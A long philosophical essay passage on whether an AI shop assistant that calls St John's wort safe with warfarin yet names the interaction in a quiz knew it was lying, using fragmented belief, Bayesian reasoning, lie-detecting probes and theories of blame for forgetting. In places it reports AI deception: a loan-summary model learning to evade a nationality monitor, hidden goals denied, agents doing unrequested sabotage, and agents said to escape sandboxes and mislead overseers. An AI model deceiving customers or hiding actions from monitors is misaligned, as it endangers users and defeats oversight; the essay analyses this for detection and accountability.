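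For Mallory, the speaker is a fictional character, not the software. Siri remained the same character while Apple's engineers changed the programs behind it, so a character can outlast the weights. Whether the shop's assistant and the quiz's assistant are the same character depends on what their users are meant to imagine, and there may be no answer. Either way, the contradiction exists only within the fiction, and outside it the shop has an unreliable instrument. This describes many chatbot exchanges reasonably well, but it fits the customer badly because she wants real advice about her medicine. Mallory accepts that some users aren't pretending, and he limits his theory to the chatbots of the time.

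Evidence that models have consistent traits counts against treating all their characters as fleeting. Ward and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 questions from a larger set and measured how much a model's score for a trait varied between draws. On questions about attitudes to gay and transgender people, GPT-4's scores varied less than GPT-3's. Models could also be consistent in how accurate and coherent their answers to factual questions were, although the researchers warn that such tests give only a limited view of belief.

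However, a recurring trait doesn't prove that there is one subject. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) makes this point about experiments in which researchers repeatedly switch on a trait inside a model. Similarly, two nurses from the same hospital may be equally patient, and someone who recognises the hospital's manner in both has still met two different people.

### What one instance reveals about another

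Even if the two instances are separate believers, the quiz answer is still evidence about the sales instance. Suppose someone made an exact copy of a pharmacist this morning, and one of the two now works at the counter while the other takes an exam. If the one taking the exam names the interaction, we have excellent evidence that the one at the counter had learned it by this morning, even though she hasn't said anything. Two instances with the same weights are in a similar position, so the information one produces is a good guide to what the other could produce.

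*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* offers some support for this. In the experiment where models reasoned about the same case several times, Smolin and Wilder used answers that followed one piece of reasoning to predict answers that followed another. The predictions were usually well above chance, though answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted better, sometimes by a wide margin. But these instances all had the same facts and differed only in their reasoning. The shop's instructions make a larger difference, and they may be what stops the model from using the information.

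An investigator can narrow the gap by copying the sales chat just before the assistant answers the customer and asking the copy the quiz question. The copy has the same weights and history as the original, so if it names the interaction, the sales instance would probably have done so too if asked at that moment.

This changes what it means to call the assistant fragmented. If believers are instances, the sales answer and the quiz answer come from two believers who disagree, so it is a category mistake to treat them as fragments of one mind. It is also a mistake to look for fragments in a store of other people's writing or, on Mallory's view, in software that believes nothing. But the sales instance may itself be fragmented, because its access table can have a row for quiz questions even if nobody asks it any. It may also be in between believing and not believing.

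Fragmentation applies more directly if the believer is the assistant persona across conversations, or a product that carries its records from one chat to the next, because both answers can then belong to one believer. The persona still lacks the shared memory and mutual correction that made Lewis a single believer. A single instance has both to some degree, so an investigator who wants to know whether the speaker in the shop had the information when it answered is safer treating the instance as the believer.

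## Knowing and lying when a mind is divided

Even if we treat a single sales chat as the speaker, whether it knew its answer was false depends on what we mean by "knew". The same is true when the speaker is a person.

Take Nadia, an invented pharmacist who learned years ago that St John's wort weakens warfarin and often explains this to trainees. On a busy afternoon, a customer who takes warfarin asks whether he can add the herb, and she tells him that he can. A minute later she picks up another patient's warfarin, slaps her forehead and runs after him. If we say that she knew her answer was false, we could mean any of three things:

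- she held the information somewhere in her mind;
- the information was within reach, so a modest cue would have brought it to bear on her answer;
- the information was active, so it was part of what she drew on when she answered.

Nadia had the information and could recall it, since seeing a label brought it back, but it wasn't active when she spoke. Schwitzgebel points out that Ben, who drives towards a bridge after reading that it is closed, can rightly say afterwards both "I knew the bridge was closed" and "I forgot the bridge was closed". Nadia can likewise say that she knew about the interaction, because she could have recalled it, and that she forgot it, because she failed to use it.

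### Held, within reach or active

David Lewis came close to endorsing the most generous sense of "knew". In *Elusive Knowledge* (1996), he says that someone knows a proposition if it is true in every possibility that their evidence leaves open, apart from those we can properly ignore. Once somebody mentions a far-fetched possibility, such as a deceiving demon, we are no longer ignoring it, and the knowledge disappears. Lewis imagines two philosophers who discuss such possibilities while walking in the bush. Their conversation destroys their knowledge of where they are, yet they find their way easily. He explains this by saying that the compartment of the mind that handles philosophical talk has lost the knowledge, while the compartment that handles navigation has kept it.

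Lewis says that what the whole person knows is "not an altogether felicitous question". If we need an answer, he suggests that a person knows whatever any one of her compartments knows. Under this rule, Nadia knew her answer was false. The rule fits awkwardly with two other features of his theory: sceptical possibilities destroy everyday knowledge once they are relevant, and nobody knows a proposition that is false in some relevant possibility. *Compartmentalized Knowledge* argues that knowledge divided among compartments lacks at least one of these features.

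The rule also doesn't account for whether a person could have used the information when she spoke. Elga and Rayo ask whether your usual way of tying your shoes involves looping the lace around your right thumb. Many people can't answer until they tie a shoe or imagine tying one, though they must have the information somewhere, or they couldn't tie their shoes. If someone answers at once and gets it wrong, it would be odd to accuse her of saying something she knew to be false.

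Information can be active in a speaker without guiding what she says. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with visual agnosia who can't report the angle of a slot in front of her or show it by turning a card to match. But when asked to put the card through the slot, she turns it correctly as she reaches out. Suppose that while doing this she guesses aloud that the slot is horizontal, when it is diagonal. The correct angle is guiding her hand, but she can't use it to answer. A speaker knowingly says something false only if the correct information is active in the fragment that guides her statement.

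Information can be active without changing the speaker's words. A salesperson who badly wants a sale may say "safe" whether she thinks the herb is safe or dangerous. If she thinks it is dangerous, that information is active when she uses it to decide what to say, perhaps by avoiding questions that would expose her.

It is harder to tell whether information was accessible, partly because a cue can reveal too much of the answer. If a colleague had asked Nadia, "Doesn't that weaken warfarin?", she might have agreed because she remembered or because she trusted him. Asking "What else is he taking?" would have been a fairer test because it doesn't suggest the answer.

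It also matters how much of her situation we keep the same. In an example from Schwitzgebel, he meets a man called Jerry at a party and will forget the name within a minute. If someone asked him for it in the hotel lobby, he would get it right if we imagine the name still fresh in his mind, but not if we imagine him in his normal state. Similarly, a question might have reminded Nadia in a quiet moment but not with six people waiting. We can choose a cue and a situation to suit our purpose, but no natural boundary separates information within reach from information that someone merely holds.

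### Knowledge without belief

If knowledge requires belief, we might be able to show that a speaker didn't know something by showing that she didn't fully believe it. The best-known challenge to this requirement is Colin Radford's example of a history student who correctly dates Queen Elizabeth's death but thinks he is guessing. In Radford's 1966 version, the student is surprised that his answers are correct and concludes that he knew some history after all.

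The philosopher David Armstrong replied that the case wasn't clear enough to test a theory. He thought we should first base an account of knowledge and belief on clearer examples, then see what it implied about the student. Radford answered that perhaps the case was clear, and that philosophers had missed this because they had learned the traditional analysis from too narrow a range of examples.

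Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, argue that even an unclear case can be useful evidence. Two theories may agree about every clear case, while only one predicts cases in which someone clearly knows something but doesn't clearly believe it. Finding such cases would support that theory.

To find out whether others shared Radford's intuition, they wrote five stories and offered passers-by on a university campus a candy bar for filling in a short questionnaire. Each participant read one story and said either whether the character knew something or whether she believed it. Thirty people answered each version.

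| Story | Said the character knew | Said the character believed |
|---|---|---|
| Kate revises a date, panics in the exam and writes the correct year as a guess | 87% | 37% |
| After a horror film about creatures that hatch in taps, Jamie shouts when a friend turns one on | 83% | 30% |
| Juliet has good evidence that student athletes are as capable as others but treats them as less able | 63% | 23% |
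| Ben drives towards a bridge after reading that it is closed | 67% | 50% |
| Tim dismisses overwhelming evidence that his wife is having an affair | 87% | 67% |

Overall, 77% of participants attributed knowledge and 41% attributed belief. When the researchers asked another 40 people directly whether someone can know something without believing it, 21 said yes. The researchers don't think a survey can settle the philosophical question. They want to show that Radford's view isn't plainly counterintuitive, so philosophers who reject it need an argument.

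They explain the results by treating knowledge as a capacity and belief as a tendency, a distinction they take from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who can juggle six balls knows how to do it even if she usually drops them. Similarly, Ben can recall that the bridge is closed, although he tends to forget. On this account, he knows that it is closed but only partly believes it.

Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, reply that participants may have taken "believe" to mean conscious, occurrent belief, while knowledge requires only dispositional belief. Kate doesn't consciously endorse the date, but she has it stored, and it presumably guided her "guess". Her panic masks her belief, just as packaging stops a fragile glass from breaking without making it less fragile.

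An ambiguity like this could produce the original results. Suppose everyone who thinks Kate knows the date also thinks she has it stored, but half of them take "believe" in the conscious sense and answer "no". Then the proportion attributing belief would be half of the 87% who attribute knowledge, or about 44%, which isn't far from the 37% in the table.

When Rose and Schaffer repeated the study and asked each participant both questions about Kate, they initially got a similar result. Of 35 participants, 18 said that she knew the date but didn't believe it. The researchers then clarified that the belief question was about whether she still held the information in her mind, even if she couldn't access it. Only 20% of participants now attributed knowledge without belief, and 61% attributed both.

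However, the added explanation makes "believe" mean almost the same as "hold somewhere", so people who thought Kate knew the date would naturally also say that she believed it. Another version avoids this problem by leaving the belief question unchanged. The researchers instead added a sleeping student to the story and asked about him first. Since people who are asleep aren't consciously endorsing anything, this encouraged participants to think of belief as something that persists when a person isn't thinking about it. Only 19% then said that Kate knew the date without believing it, which is good evidence that the ambiguity affected the original answers, at least about Kate.

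It is less informative about conflicted characters. Rose and Schaffer suspected that disapproval of Juliet's prejudice had distorted people's answers about her, so they replaced her with an absent-minded professor who thinks it is Saturday but behaves as if it were Wednesday. The share of people attributing knowledge fell from 76% for Juliet to 51% for the professor, while the share attributing belief rose from 19% to 40%. Rose and Schaffer conclude that such cases are unclear.

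They set Ben and Tim aside because the differences between knowledge and belief in those stories weren't statistically significant. But with only 30 answers to each question, gaps of 17 and 20 percentage points are weak evidence for or against a real difference, and these two stories are among the most similar to the case of a speaker who contradicts himself. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) reports four more studies and argues that philosophers shouldn't assume by default that knowledge requires belief.

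On either side of this dispute, the shop's assistant could know about the interaction without fitting the whole stereotype of a believer. If knowledge is a capacity, the assistant could know about the interaction without fully believing in it. If Rose and Schaffer are right, knowledge requires belief only in an undemanding sense, and an in-between believer could meet that requirement. To conclude that the assistant didn't know because it doesn't fit the whole stereotype, we would need a stricter view, like that of Radford's critics who argued that the student didn't believe the date and so didn't know it.

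### What a liar has to believe

On the traditional definition, a liar has to believe her statement is false. If her mind is divided, we have to decide which of her beliefs counts. According to Elga and Rayo, Robert Stalnaker's work relies on the principle that a person believes whatever follows from any one of her belief states.

Lewis's muddle about Princeton shows that this principle doesn't work well with the definition of lying. Suppose that on Nassau Street he tells a visitor that the street runs east–west. The picture he uses on the train implies that it runs north–south, so according to the principle he believes his statement is false. Since he wants the visitor to believe him, he would be lying, but he plainly isn't.

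We have to judge whether he is lying by the fragment that is active when he speaks. Elga and Rayo prefer to decide what someone believes by looking at the access table as a whole, but that gives the right answer only in the visitor's case. His behaviour as a whole doesn't fit the belief that the street runs north–south, so he isn't lying to the visitor. Suppose, though, that on the train, where he is sure that the street runs north–south, he tells a rival that it runs east–west to send him the wrong way. He is lying to the rival, but his table is the same as before, so by that test he still has no settled belief about the street.

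In-between belief raises a similar problem. Some philosophers, including John Searle, have held that a person can sincerely assert only what she believes. Schwitzgebel can't accept this, because in his main version of Juliet's story she sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent without fully believing it. He suggests two alternatives but doesn't choose between them. Sincerity may require only that the speaker judges her statement to be true, where a judgment is a passing endorsement of a thought. Or it may require a set of dispositions that is enough for sincerity but not for belief.

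On David Hunter's view, Juliet's everyday conduct shows that she believes the races are unequal. If lying depends on a speaker's deeper attitude, she would then be lying whenever she tried to persuade an audience that they are equal. Her students may reasonably doubt how deep her convictions go, but she isn't trying to make anyone believe something she judges to be false. Whether she is lying depends more on what she judges to be true as she speaks than on how she tends to behave elsewhere.

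But a test based only on conscious judgment would excuse some practised liars. A shop worker who has told hundreds of customers that a herb is safe may no longer think "this is false" when she says it. She is still lying if she readily tells colleagues about the danger and keeps customers away from the leaflet that mentions it. We can tell this from her dispositions during the conversation, such as how she handles a question that comes close to the truth. The same test works for a language model, whether or not it is conscious.

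Judging speakers by their state at the time also fits how we talk about deception. Schwitzgebel imagines that the man at the party is really the philosopher Daniel Dennett, pretending to be his colleague Jerry Fodor. If we want to know whether the trick worked, we can say that Schwitzgebel believed the man's name was Jerry, even though he would soon forget it. If we want to know whether he had learned the name, we would be more hesitant to say he believed it. What he will remember later matters to whether he learned the name but has little to do with whether Dennett fooled him.

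### Self-deception

Nadia forgot the interaction because she was busy, but sometimes a person has a motive for not facing what she knows. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel open with a scene from Eugene O'Neill's play *Where the Cross Is Made* in which a son describes his father, who still watches for a ship that sank three years earlier, even though he was the first to hear about the wreck. The son insists that his father knows the ship is lost but won't believe it, because he couldn't go on living if he did.

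Tim, the husband in their fifth story, has overheard his wife say "I love you, Mark" on the telephone. She once confessed to the affair, but when he loudly insisted that she was joking, she agreed. When his friend Dan points out some of the evidence, Tim decides that Dan is jealous. He also turns away a woman who flirts with him, because he doesn't want to endanger his marriage. Yet when he answers the phone and nobody is there, he sometimes wonders whether it was his wife's lover, then tells himself that the idea is ridiculous.

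Suppose Tim tells Dan that his marriage is in good shape. Most participants thought Tim knew about the affair, and he certainly holds the information in some form. But he can't retrieve it the way Nadia could retrieve hers. She needed only to see a label, whereas Tim has heard a confession, and further hints might only make him protest more. The information still makes him anxious and puts images into his head that he can't quite get rid of, but it isn't part of the view of his marriage that he expresses to Dan.

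Unlike Tim, an invented husband named Tom accepts that his wife is having an affair. He has already seen a divorce lawyer, but he tells Dan that all is well to save face. Tom is hiding what he accepts, as Joe does when he lies about his beer. Tim relies on his false view of the marriage even when nobody is watching, so he is more like Geraldine, who sincerely denies that her son uses drugs. Tim bears some responsibility for his mistake because of how he treats the evidence, but he isn't lying to Dan.

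The contrast is sometimes less sharp. If Dan calls just as Tim is wondering about a lover, and Tim says everything is fine to get him off the phone, Tim is much closer to lying, because at that moment he is considering the truth and saying something else.

Schwitzgebel notes that philosophers disagree about self-deception much as they do about Juliet. Some think the self-deceiver believes what he says, while others think he believes what he denies, believes both, or shifts between the two. Kent Bach distinguishes what a self-deceiver thinks from what he believes, so on his view Tim believes that his wife is unfaithful even though he thinks she isn't. Combined with the traditional definition of lying, this implies that Tim lies to Dan every time he praises his marriage. Schwitzgebel prefers Eric Funkhouser's view that self-deceivers are in between. We can accept either view of what Tim believes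 overall and still distinguish him from Tom, as long as we judge lies by what the speaker draws on when he speaks.

### Knowing falsehood and carelessness

Suppose Ben is tapping his fingers to the music as he drives, and he tells a passenger that they can cross the bridge in ten minutes. On Schwitzgebel's account of knowledge, Ben has said something false while knowing it was false. But nobody would call him dishonest. We can accept that he knew and still deny that he spoke against what he knew, because that would require the information to be active when he spoke.

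The active sense therefore fits "knowing falsehood" best. It also explains why a forgetful speaker can honestly say "I knew that", meaning that they had the information, without admitting that they withheld it. Elga and Rayo point out that if someone told you that "dreamt" is an English word ending in MT, you might think "I knew that already", even if you had just failed to find such a word.

Whether a speaker held the information matters for a different purpose, deciding what would help her. Nadia needs a reminder before she answers questions about herbs, while a pharmacist who never learned about the interaction needs to be taught.

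A speaker is more to blame for carelessness if she could easily have recalled the relevant information. Nadia was advising a patient about a drug she knew to be dangerous in the wrong combination, and one routine question might have reminded her of the interaction. The patient can fairly complain that she should have stopped to check. He would have less reason to complain if no ordinary check could have reminded her.

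An assistant may not be responsible for its mistakes the way Nadia is, but the shop can still be careless. If its developers learn that a simple instruction to check for drug interactions would make the assistant warn customers, but leave it out, they can't excuse themselves by showing that the assistant wasn't lying.

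## When contradictory answers show that a system knew

Suppose an investigator asks the supplement shop assistant the same question in the sales chat and in a quiz. In the chat it says that St John's wort is safe with warfarin, but in the quiz it names the interaction. She has confirmed that the same model answered in both settings and has repeated the question often enough to rule out slips. Neither setting gave the assistant new evidence. What she can conclude depends on what kind of beliefs the assistant has.

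| If the assistant has | It held the truth | The truth was available in the sales chat | It spoke against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unified body of belief | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the quiz answer is the sincere one |
| Fragmented beliefs | Yes, in at least one fragment | Not shown | Not shown |
| In-between belief | Only partly | Not shown | Not shown |
| No beliefs | No, though its weights may store the information | No belief to be available | No |

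The top row is the only case in which the contradiction shows that the assistant knowingly gave a false answer. If the assistant's beliefs are fragmented, the quiz doesn't show which fragment guided the sales answer. If the assistant is in between believing and not believing, the quiz reveals only some of its dispositions. Even someone who treats knowledge as a capacity would need further evidence that the assistant used what it knew when it answered the customer.

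All four kinds of system can produce the contradiction, so the investigator has to work out how likely each explanation is.

### An example with numbers

We can do this with Bayes' theorem. We start with a probability for each hypothesis, multiply it by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and divide each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 1. The numbers below are invented. The last hypothesis covers both in-between belief and no belief.

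| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of the contradiction | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It spoke against available information | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| It had the information but did not reach it | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| It had no settled belief | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

The products add up to 0.70, so the probability that the assistant spoke against available information rises from 0.1 to 0.09/0.70, or about 0.13. The contradiction mainly counts against the hypothesis that the assistant had no settled belief, because a system without one is less likely to give such an orderly pattern of answers.

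The contradiction doesn't help the investigator tell lying from failed access. A liar and an assistant that can't reach the information are equally likely to contradict themselves, so failed access is still five times as likely as lying, as it was before the investigator saw the contradiction. More contradictions of the same kind won't help much. Even if they ruled out the possibility that the assistant has no settled belief, the probability of lying would rise only to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17.

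Someone more suspicious might start with probabilities of 0.5 for lying and 0.1 for failed access. She would end up at 0.64 for lying, but most of that comes from her starting probabilities.

Now suppose the assistant wrote out its reasoning before it answered the customer, and noted there that the herb weakens warfarin. Say the chance of this is 0.6 if the assistant spoke against available information and 0.02 under either of the other hypotheses. Multiplying again gives 0.054, 0.009 and 0.0032, which add up to 0.0662. The probability that the assistant spoke against available information is now 0.054/0.0662, or about 0.82.

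This calculation treats the mention and the contradiction as independent under each hypothesis, which may not be quite right. An assistant that normally fails to recall the interaction but happens to write it down would probably go on to warn the customer, so it would mention the interaction and then call the herb safe even less often than the calculation assumes. But some models may often write down facts that have no effect on their answers. If the chance of such a mention under failed access were 0.2 instead of 0.02, the probability of lying would be only about 0.37.

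The investigator also has to read the reasoning in full, in case the assistant thought the customer had stopped taking warfarin. If the reasoning doesn't mention the interaction, the probability that the assistant lied falls to about 0.06. It doesn't fall to zero, because a model can use information without writing it down.

### The truth in the same conversation

Reasoning is such strong evidence because it comes from the instance that gave the false answer. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, make a similar distinction in their work on detecting falsehoods. They accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes a statement in a given context:

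- the context contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the result of a search;
- the model affirms the statement when researchers remove a source of pressure and change as little else as possible;
- the model did well in training that required it to take the statement as true.

A contextual falsehood is a false answer that contradicts something earlier in the conversation. To identify any other kind of falsehood, researchers need information about the model that isn't in the transcript.

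The shop's case would become contextual if the assistant looked up St John's wort in a database of drug interactions, received a warning about warfarin, and then told the customer that the two were safe to take together. The investigator would no longer have to rely on a quiz that a different instance took. She would still have to check that the warning affected the assistant, because models sometimes fail to use information in their context, especially when other text interferes. She could copy the chat up to the point just before the answer and ask there what the database had returned. A correct reply would show that the assistant could retrieve the warning, though not that the warning was active when it answered the customer.

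*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* reports that models' beliefs change meaningfully as they reason. A mention of the interaction in the sentence before the answer is therefore better evidence that the assistant knew about it when it answered than a mention several pages earlier, because the assistant may have changed its view in between.

### Correct use elsewhere in the task

An assistant can also reveal what information it has available by acting on it. The note on the order form was weak evidence, because a different fragment could have supplied it. The evidence is stronger when the assistant uses the information to protect its false answer. For example, it might send the customer the product leaflet but delete the line about warfarin. A fragment that represents the combination as harmless would give it no reason to delete only that line.

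Real incidents raise the same question. Hollinsworth and colleagues refer to several in which AI agents, working without supervision, escaped their restricted environments, hacked companies and governments, and tried to mislead people. The agents seemed aware that their overseers would object. Where an agent hid an action so that it could continue, the hiding is good evidence that it knew what it was doing. A false report at the end of a long task is weaker evidence, since the agent may have lost track of what it had done many steps earlier. To judge a particular incident, an investigator would need to know what the agent did between the act and the report.

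### Errors that follow an incentive

Removing the sale while keeping everything else the same can distinguish a liar from a fragmented assistant if the sale affects only what the assistant chooses to say. The test can fail because training can make a sale also affect what the assistant recalls.

Suppose the shop trains its assistant by rewarding completed sales. The customer leaves if the assistant mentions the interaction but buys the herb if it says "safe", so only the second answer is rewarded. Training strengthens whatever produced that answer, which could equally be a habit of recalling the danger and concealing it or a tendency not to recall the danger in sales chats. Both earn the same reward, so training on sales alone doesn't favour concealment over forgetting. In either case, the assistant gives the wrong answer when a sale is at stake and warns customers again when there is no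 sale to lose.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of lying assistants would make errors that favor the sale. If nothing in training had connected selling with pharmacology, perhaps only 10% of assistants with failed access would do the same, and the pattern would multiply the odds of lying over failed access by eight. If the shop had trained the assistant on sales, the 10% might be 60%, and the odds would rise by only a third.

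Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, draw a related distinction between conditioned and tactical deception. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then run out and play. The deception is tactical if the dog wants its owner to believe something false, and conditioned if the dog has learned only that whining opens the door. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Such a model has probably just learned to respond to the name, without any plan to make Alice believe anything.

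Their most useful example for the shop is a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications. Another instance read each summary and decided whether to grant the loan. The rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. Smith and colleagues think the model may have planned to conceal the information, or may merely have acquired a reflex to write more critically about some people. Because the training task was so narrow, they would guess that it was a reflex, but they say only further investigation could settle this.

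People's access to information can also change to suit a purpose. Bernecker's *On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting* describes experiments in which psychologists tell some participants to forget what they have just learned or recalled. In one, participants told to forget later recalled about 24% fewer events from their previous week than those told to remember. The usual explanation is that the instruction temporarily makes the memories harder to retrieve, though some participants may have tried less hard.

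This weakens one of the grounds *Telling FIBS* gives for attributing a belief to a model. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model as having believed a statement under pressure if it affirms the statement once the pressure is gone. An assistant whose training kept it from using its pharmacology knowledge in sales chats would meet this condition, even though it could not access its knowledge of the drug interaction when it spoke. Smith and colleagues similarly point out that some prompts seem to change what a model believes. A model that contradicts an answer it gave in another context may therefore be honest both times.

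A better test uses incentives that were absent from the assistant's training. Suppose an investigator tells the assistant that the shop now makes more from a different product and wants to talk customers out of buying St John's wort. If the assistant was lying, it already has the interaction available and can mention the danger at once. If it can't reach the information, it would have to give other reasons, such as price. The test isn't decisive, because looking for drawbacks may itself lead the assistant to the interaction.

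Smith and colleagues suggest watching whether the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it does, the behaviour is probably conditioned. The equivalent test in the shop would use a customer who makes it plain that she doesn't believe sales talk. She should avoid mentioning drugs or doctors, since that would remind the assistant of the pharmacology.

### Signals inside the model

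Sometimes nothing in a model's behaviour distinguishes a lie from an honest answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues created such a case with two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. Training had given one of them this goal, but the other did not have it. They removed the models' reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure.

They then tried to distinguish the lying denials from the honest ones with probes. They had trained these probes on 163,016 transcripts in which the context alone determines whether a reply is false. In many of them, a user asks the assistant whether its previous answer was accurate, and the assistant replies truthfully or falsely. The probe used in the comparison flagged 94% of the lying denials and 3% of the honest ones.

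This shows that identical words can have detectably different causes. However, the honest model had no hidden goal to report, whereas a fragmented assistant has the information about warfarin and fails to use it. The experiment therefore separates lying from honest ignorance, but doesn't show how the probe would respond when a model fails to access information it has. Researchers could test this by training another model to have information that it can't access in a particular setting, then checking whether the probe doesn't activate when the model gives a false answer there.

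If the probe did stay negative, and its error rates carried over to the shop, a positive reading during the sales answer would be about as informative as the reasoning was. It would raise the probability of lying from 0.13, where the contradiction left it, to about 0.82 again. If the probe instead responded to any stored information that conflicted with the answer, a positive reading wouldn't favour lying over failed access.

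Even with a good probe, the shop needs some prior reason to suspect a lie. If it ran this probe on every answer, and one answer in 1,000 was a lie, only about 3% of the flagged answers would be lies.

The timing of the reading also matters. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden second task that the user hadn't requested. After each of the agent's actions, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's readings for the replies "Yes" and "No", both of which they supplied. The probes did slightly better than the strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions, with an AUC of 98.7% against 97.7% on one set of scenarios. This is a practical way to catch sabotage, but the inserted question is a new elicitation condition, so the reading may reflect what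 the agent can access when someone asks about its conduct. In the supplement case, the investigator should take her reading while the assistant is telling the customer that the herb is safe.

In a result closer to the shop's problem, the probes also detected false answers from widely used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, when researchers pressured the models on politically sensitive topics. The probes were trained mainly on conversations that contained the truth. If they respond the same way when a model denies facts it learned in training, that is some evidence that the model is lying rather than failing to recall them.

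### Excuses for liars and defences for people

An investigator can reject a claim about fragments that predicts nothing. Otherwise, any liar could escape blame by claiming that a different fragment was speaking, and a defender could add a new fragment for every false statement. If a defender says that the assistant couldn't access its information about the interaction in sales chats, then the assistant should also leave the warning out of its private notes, have no reason to cut the line from the leaflet, and do better after a neutral reminder. A liar will usually fail at least one of these tests.

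American law handles contradictions in roughly this way. Under the U.S. Code's *False declarations before grand jury or court*, a prosecutor can charge a witness who knowingly makes two statements under oath that can't both be true, without having to show which is false. But the witness has a defence if she believed each statement when she made it.

Convictions are still possible despite this defence. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the convictions of a defendant named Stoudemire, who had argued that his two sworn statements did not irreconcilably contradict each other. A claim to have forgotten can also be challenged. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Comparison Of Perjury Statutes*, circumstantial evidence can establish a defendant's state of mind, which in perjury cases usually means whether she really had no memory of something. In another case it cites,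 a court reversed a conviction because the questions put to the witness did not irreconcilably conflict. The supplement case raises the same issue if someone asks about safety in one setting and about the drug's strength in the other.

Another objection is that we wouldn't accept this defence from a person. If a pharmacist told a customer that the herb was safe and passed an exam on the interaction the same afternoon, few people would accept fragmented beliefs as an excuse. But we do accept the defence in plainer words. "I forgot" and "it didn't occur to me" both mean that the speaker had information and didn't use it, and the U.S. Code excuses a witness who believed what she said, even if it contradicts her other testimony.

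We are more sceptical of the pharmacist because she remembers the afternoon, can compare her two answers, and gives advice about drugs for a living. We also know from experience that trained people rarely forget such a fact with every customer who takes warfarin. Language models lose track of facts in some settings much more readily, so the same contradiction is weaker evidence against them. The two sworn statements are also more alike than the assistant's two answers, since the witness gave both under oath, in proceedings that encouraged her to think carefully about the truth. A change of setting would also be a poor explanation if a model contradicted itself between two well-matched quizzes.

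What people can't do is escape all criticism by showing that they forgot.

### Fault without knowledge

We blame people for forgetting, even though forgetting seems to take away both the control over one's actions and the awareness of them that philosophers usually require for blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of a babysitter who knows about an infant's food allergy but doesn't think of it, and feeds her the food she is allergic to.

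Michael Zimmerman would not blame her directly. He argues that a belief we aren't thinking about can't be part of our reason for acting, so we don't defy it when we act wrongly. On his view, someone who does wrong in ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for the ignorance, which must have come from something she did earlier while aware that it was wrong. If she wasn't aware then either, we have to ask whether she was to blame for that ignorance too. She is therefore to blame only if we eventually reach an act that she consciously believed to be wrong, and such acts may be rare. Most philosophers think this excuses far too many people.

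His critics reply that background beliefs often shape our reasons. Someone who goes to the park for a break from work may be influenced by the belief that his friends often meet there, without thinking about it. A man who plans an attack and thinks only about how to avoid being caught can still be acting despite his belief that it is wrong. This reply is convincing for the attacker, whose belief could be active in his planning, but less so for the babysitter, who merely held the information about the allergy and didn't draw on it when she acted. If she is at fault, it must be for failing to remember.

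Bernecker discusses three ways to explain such a fault. On the tracing account, we look for an earlier choice that led to the lapse. A man who has repeatedly forgotten his partner's birthday is more to blame than one who forgets it for the first time, because he could have known that he was likely to forget and set a reminder while he still had the date in mind. We also expect more precautions when more is at stake, so someone who has to remember that a baby is in a hot car should check more than once.

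The tracing account doesn't cover a reliable person's first lapse, because she had no reason to distrust her memory. One alternative is to ask whether a rational person in her position would have remembered. Bernecker thinks nobody can say precisely how hard such a person would search her memory, or what she would find.

According to the remaining account, attributionism, people are to blame for lapses that express their attitudes, such as a husband's indifference to his wife. This account cannot easily explain why we blame people whose attitudes are good. George Sher's example is Alessandra, who leaves her dog in a hot car while she deals with an unexpected problem at her children's school. If she loves the dog and has always looked after it well, we would have to invent a flaw in her character to blame her on this account.

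Sher holds people responsible for falling below an objective standard when their lack of awareness comes from their own attitudes, dispositions and traits, provided they could have done better. Kimberly Ferzan, who reviewed his book for Jotwell, isn't persuaded that this justifies punishment. Everyone constantly forgets things and fails to notice risks, and she sees no moral defect in that. She also finds Sher's appeal to causes too mechanical. Her worry is stronger in the case of the shop's assistant, because its lapses certainly come from its own dispositions, yet few people would blame it for that reason alone.

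### Responsibility for a divided system

Most of these accounts give little reason to blame the assistant. It made no earlier choice to neglect pharmacology, and its omission probably doesn't express an attitude towards the customer. Its developers and the shop did make choices, so the tracing account applies to them fairly easily.

Suppose the shop's own tests show that the assistant names the interaction in quizzes but leaves it out of sales chats. From then on, the shop is like the man who knows he forgets birthdays, except that the customer could be seriously harmed. The shop can add an instruction to check for interactions, require a database search before any advice about medicines, or send such questions to a pharmacist. If it does none of these and the assistant misleads a patient, we can trace the harm to a choice the shop made knowing the risk, even if it didn't know that this particular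 customer would receive bad advice. Some philosophers, including Alexander Guerrero, Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless, hold that awareness of a risk can be enough for blame.

A shop that never runs the tests can give the excuse that it didn't know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William FitzPatrick thinks people are to blame for ignorance that results from vices such as laziness, overconfidence or incuriosity, if they could reasonably have been expected to find out. Neil Levy objects that someone who doesn't see his laziness as a vice has no reason, from his own point of view, to correct it, so it isn't reasonable to expect him to. This objection has some force for a person with a distorted moral outlook, but much less for a business that sells herbal products to patients. The business can run a test without changing its moral outlook, and it can learn from published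 studies that models give different answers in different settings.

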